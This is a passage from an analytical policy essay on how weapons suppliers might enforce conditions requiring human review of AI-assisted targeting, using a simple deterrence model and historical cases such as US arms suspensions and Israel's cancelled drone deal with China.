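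Outsiders would have much more trouble detecting violations in AI targeting, because a careless review leaves no fragments or markings to trace. The best evidence on Lavender came from insiders, and so did the reports that led Microsoft to act against Unit 8200. A supplier could therefore ask the ally to give its targeting officers a confidential way to contact the joint panel that reviews harmful strikes, and to promise not to punish those who use it. This would cost far less than a team of inspectors, though officers who feared prosecution for revealing secrets might still prefer to talk to a reporter.

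### When a recipient has reason to comply

These cases help estimate the terms in the earlier deterrence calculation, in which a recipient keeps a condition if its gain from breaking it is less than *p* × *s* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *s* is the chance that the supplier then acts, and *L* is the recipient's loss if it does.

The values in this table are illustrative, with the loss from a full cut-off set at 100.

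| Situation | *p* | *s* | *L* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring and a reluctant supplier | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 3 |
| Three times the detection | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 9 |
| A supplier that acts half the time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 |
| Both improvements | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 45 |
| A milder penalty that the supplier is readier to use | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40 | 7.2 |

An ally that gains 10 by dropping human review would break the condition in the first two situations and keep it in the third. With a supplier this reluctant to act, even perfect detection would raise its expected loss only to 10. Better audits are therefore of limited use until the ally believes someone will act on them. In Sudan, for example, governments have had evidence for two years, and more of it would probably change little.

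The record allows only a rough estimate of *s*. The Congressional Research Service's histories describe six occasions between 1978 and 2007 when an administration concluded that a buyer may have broken its agreement. Five involved Israel, and one involved Argentina, which had used American equipment to occupy the Falkland Islands. Three of the six led to a suspension. Half is too high an estimate for breaches in general, though, because the six cases leave out breaches that officials never acknowledged, such as the strikes in Yemen that embassy staff did not report.

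Most suspensions were also brief. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the United States held back 16 aircraft and released all of them within ten weeks. It resumed deliveries to Argentina in less than five months. If a recipient's loss from a four-year cut-off is set at 100, its loss from an eight-month one might be about 17. With the probabilities in the table's first row, the expected loss would then be only 0.5.

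Penalizing an ally by mistake also weakens deterrence. Suppose an ally that keeps its promises still has a 5% chance of a penalty, perhaps because shelling destroyed its logs. In the third situation, cheating raises that chance from 5% to 15%, so the extra loss from cheating is 10 rather than 15. A supplier should therefore let the ally explain missing records before imposing a penalty.

### Why suppliers seldom act

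A supplier usually needs the ally for the same reasons it sold the weapons, and it may also need the sale. At the Geneva Academy seminar, an expert said the US Army had told its staff to find foreign buyers for Javelin anti-tank missiles because a larger total order would lower the price the Army paid. An official who proposes suspending a buyer may therefore be raising costs for colleagues. The commercial emphasis that the Stimson Center sees in the February 2026 arms transfer order strengthens these motives to keep selling.

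Officials are probably more reluctant to find a substantial violation because the formal penalty is severe. Such a finding ends credit, sales and deliveries all at once, and no administration between 1976 and 2012 wanted to do that to an ally. Instead, administrations said that a violation "may" have occurred and either took a smaller step or did nothing.

A supplier could agree on smaller steps in advance. If an audit found that officers had exceeded their caseload limit, the supplier might first require retraining, then stop software updates that add new classes of target, and then switch off target nominations. The last row of the table shows why this could work better than a threat to end all sales. The penalty is 40% as large, but the supplier is six times as likely to impose it, so the expected loss more than doubles.

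A penalty can also be too small. American law bars Israel from using U.S. loan guarantees to build settlements in occupied territory. In several years the United States reduced the guarantees by its estimate of what Israel had spent on settlements, which came to $289.5 million in 2003. This was nearly automatic, since officials needed only a figure for the spending. But losing a guarantee only makes borrowing more expensive. If the guarantee lowered Israel's interest rate by one percentage point, losing it would have cost about $2.9 million a year. DAWN says the cuts had no impact.

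### Israel's arms deals with China

American pressure on Israel worked much better when the dispute concerned China. In 2005, when Israel planned to upgrade China's Harpy attack drones, the United States suspended Israel from F-35 development and restricted other defence ties. According to the Congressional Research Service, Israel cancelled the deal, agreed to consult Washington on sensitive exports and set up its own agency to control them.

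The effect lasted beyond that one contract. In 2006 Israel reportedly froze a $100 million deal to upgrade Venezuela's American-made F-16s. Three years later an Israeli company reportedly left a joint bid to sell fighters to India, after the Pentagon worried about American technology in the aircraft.

The calculation explains the difference fairly well. Israel stood to gain the profit from a contract and lose its place in the most important fighter programme of the period. It had good reason to believe the American threat, because the drones might one day have been used against American forces or their partners. An ally that drops human review during a war may gain much more than a contract's profit, and the people at risk are usually foreign civilians.

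A supplier might therefore be more willing to enforce a condition on human judgment if a breach also endangered its own troops. In a joint operation, a program that mistakes a friendly convoy for an enemy one could kill the supplier's soldiers. A condition written for such operations could require the same review for every target in the area, which would also benefit foreign civilians. The condition would not help civilians in a war that the ally fights alone.

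### Replacing the supplier

The loss also depends on what the recipient can get elsewhere. If another supplier or a domestic factory can replace half of what it would lose, the penalty falls from 100 to 50, and the expected loss in the third situation from 15 to 7.5.

Israel has repeatedly reduced its exposure by making weapons at home. It made its own cluster weapons after the 1982 ban, and in January 2025 its defence ministry hired the Israeli company Elbit Systems to produce heavy bombs. The hold on American bombs was probably one reason, but not the only one. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office had called for more independence in weapons production in March 2024, two months before the hold. Israel was also running low on some munitions, and world demand for certain weapons was high.

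An Israeli analyst quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that Israel had previously refrained from making some munitions mainly because buying them with American aid was cheaper. The aid had thus preserved some American leverage. Each time Washington used that leverage, it gave Israel a stronger reason to accept the higher cost of making its own. A supplier can expect a threat to work less well the second time, especially if several years have passed.

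Few countries have an arms industry like Israel's, but most can look for another seller. DAWN estimates that the United States supplied 45% of the weapons sold to the Middle East and North Africa between 2000 and 2019, which made it the largest supplier but left more than half of the market to others. A Gulf ministry that disliked an American logging clause could approach many other companies.

How easily a buyer can switch depends on the item. A targeting program that runs on ordinary computers may take a year or two to replace, and an ally with good engineers and its own drone video might need less time. Satellites and fighter jets take far longer. If a supplier attached the review condition only to its software, the ally could avoid the condition by switching to other software. This would be harder if the condition also covered satellite data or guided bombs, but enforcing it would then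 do more damage to the ally's defence.

Suppliers could also act together. During the war in Gaza, several governments, including Britain, Canada and Spain, limited some of their arms trade with Israel. But the United States was a far more important supplier than any of them, and it held back little besides the heavy bombs. A common condition would be most effective if an ally's two or three largest suppliers adopted it, even if no others did.

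### Does cutting supply forfeit influence?

Defenders of continued sales argue that a supplier has influence only while it is supplying something. If it leaves, they say, a less scrupulous seller can take its place, and civilians are no safer. The deterrence calculation supports part of this argument, because once an ally has nothing left to lose, *L* falls to zero and the supplier can no longer pressure it. With AI targeting, the supplier would also lose its access to logs and place in joint exercises.

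DAWN replies that ending military support does not end a relationship. Governments with a shared interest in fighting terrorism can still exchange intelligence, and the United States could pay Egypt for priority passage through the Suez Canal instead of giving it weapons. DAWN also doubts that military support gives the United States much influence, since it finds little evidence that the support has won significant concessions. It argues that the United States must avoid contributing to abuses even if rival sellers are willing to.

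DAWN is as critical of conditions as it is of unconditional sales. It says conditions let Washington appear concerned while most of the aid continues, and encourage governments to arrest people whose release they can later trade for aid. Similarly, an ally might let its target review procedures slip before a negotiation so it could offer to improve them as a concession. A supplier could prevent this by setting the required standard of review in advance and giving no reward for a return to it.

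DAWN's evidence on whether conditions can change behaviour is weaker than its conclusion. It calls the effect of past suspensions negligible, but it also points out that the United States has hardly ever withheld a large share of its support over human rights. The record therefore shows that small, short penalties achieve little, but not that a large one would fail. The dispute over Chinese drones suggests that a credible threat to something valuable can succeed, at least on a narrow demand. Similarly, the failure of French arms sales to restrain Saudi Arabia and the Emirates is evidence only against influence through sales alone.

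Other recipients also watch how a supplier responds to violations. Suppose a supplier has ten allies under the same condition and cuts one off for breaking it. The supplier loses its influence over that ally, but if the other nine now think it will punish violations 20% of the time instead of 10%, each one's expected loss from breaking the condition doubles from 3 to 6. Punishing a weak ally while sparing a powerful one that had done the same would have the opposite effect.

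A supplier can keep some influence after a cut-off if the ally knows how to end it. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a suspended buyer has to give assurances that satisfy the president. A supplier of AI targeting should also ask for proof, as the draft law on targeting organisations does. The United States relied on written limits when it resumed cluster munition exports to Israel in 1988, and in 2006 it needed UN mine-clearance staff to show that Israel might have broken them.
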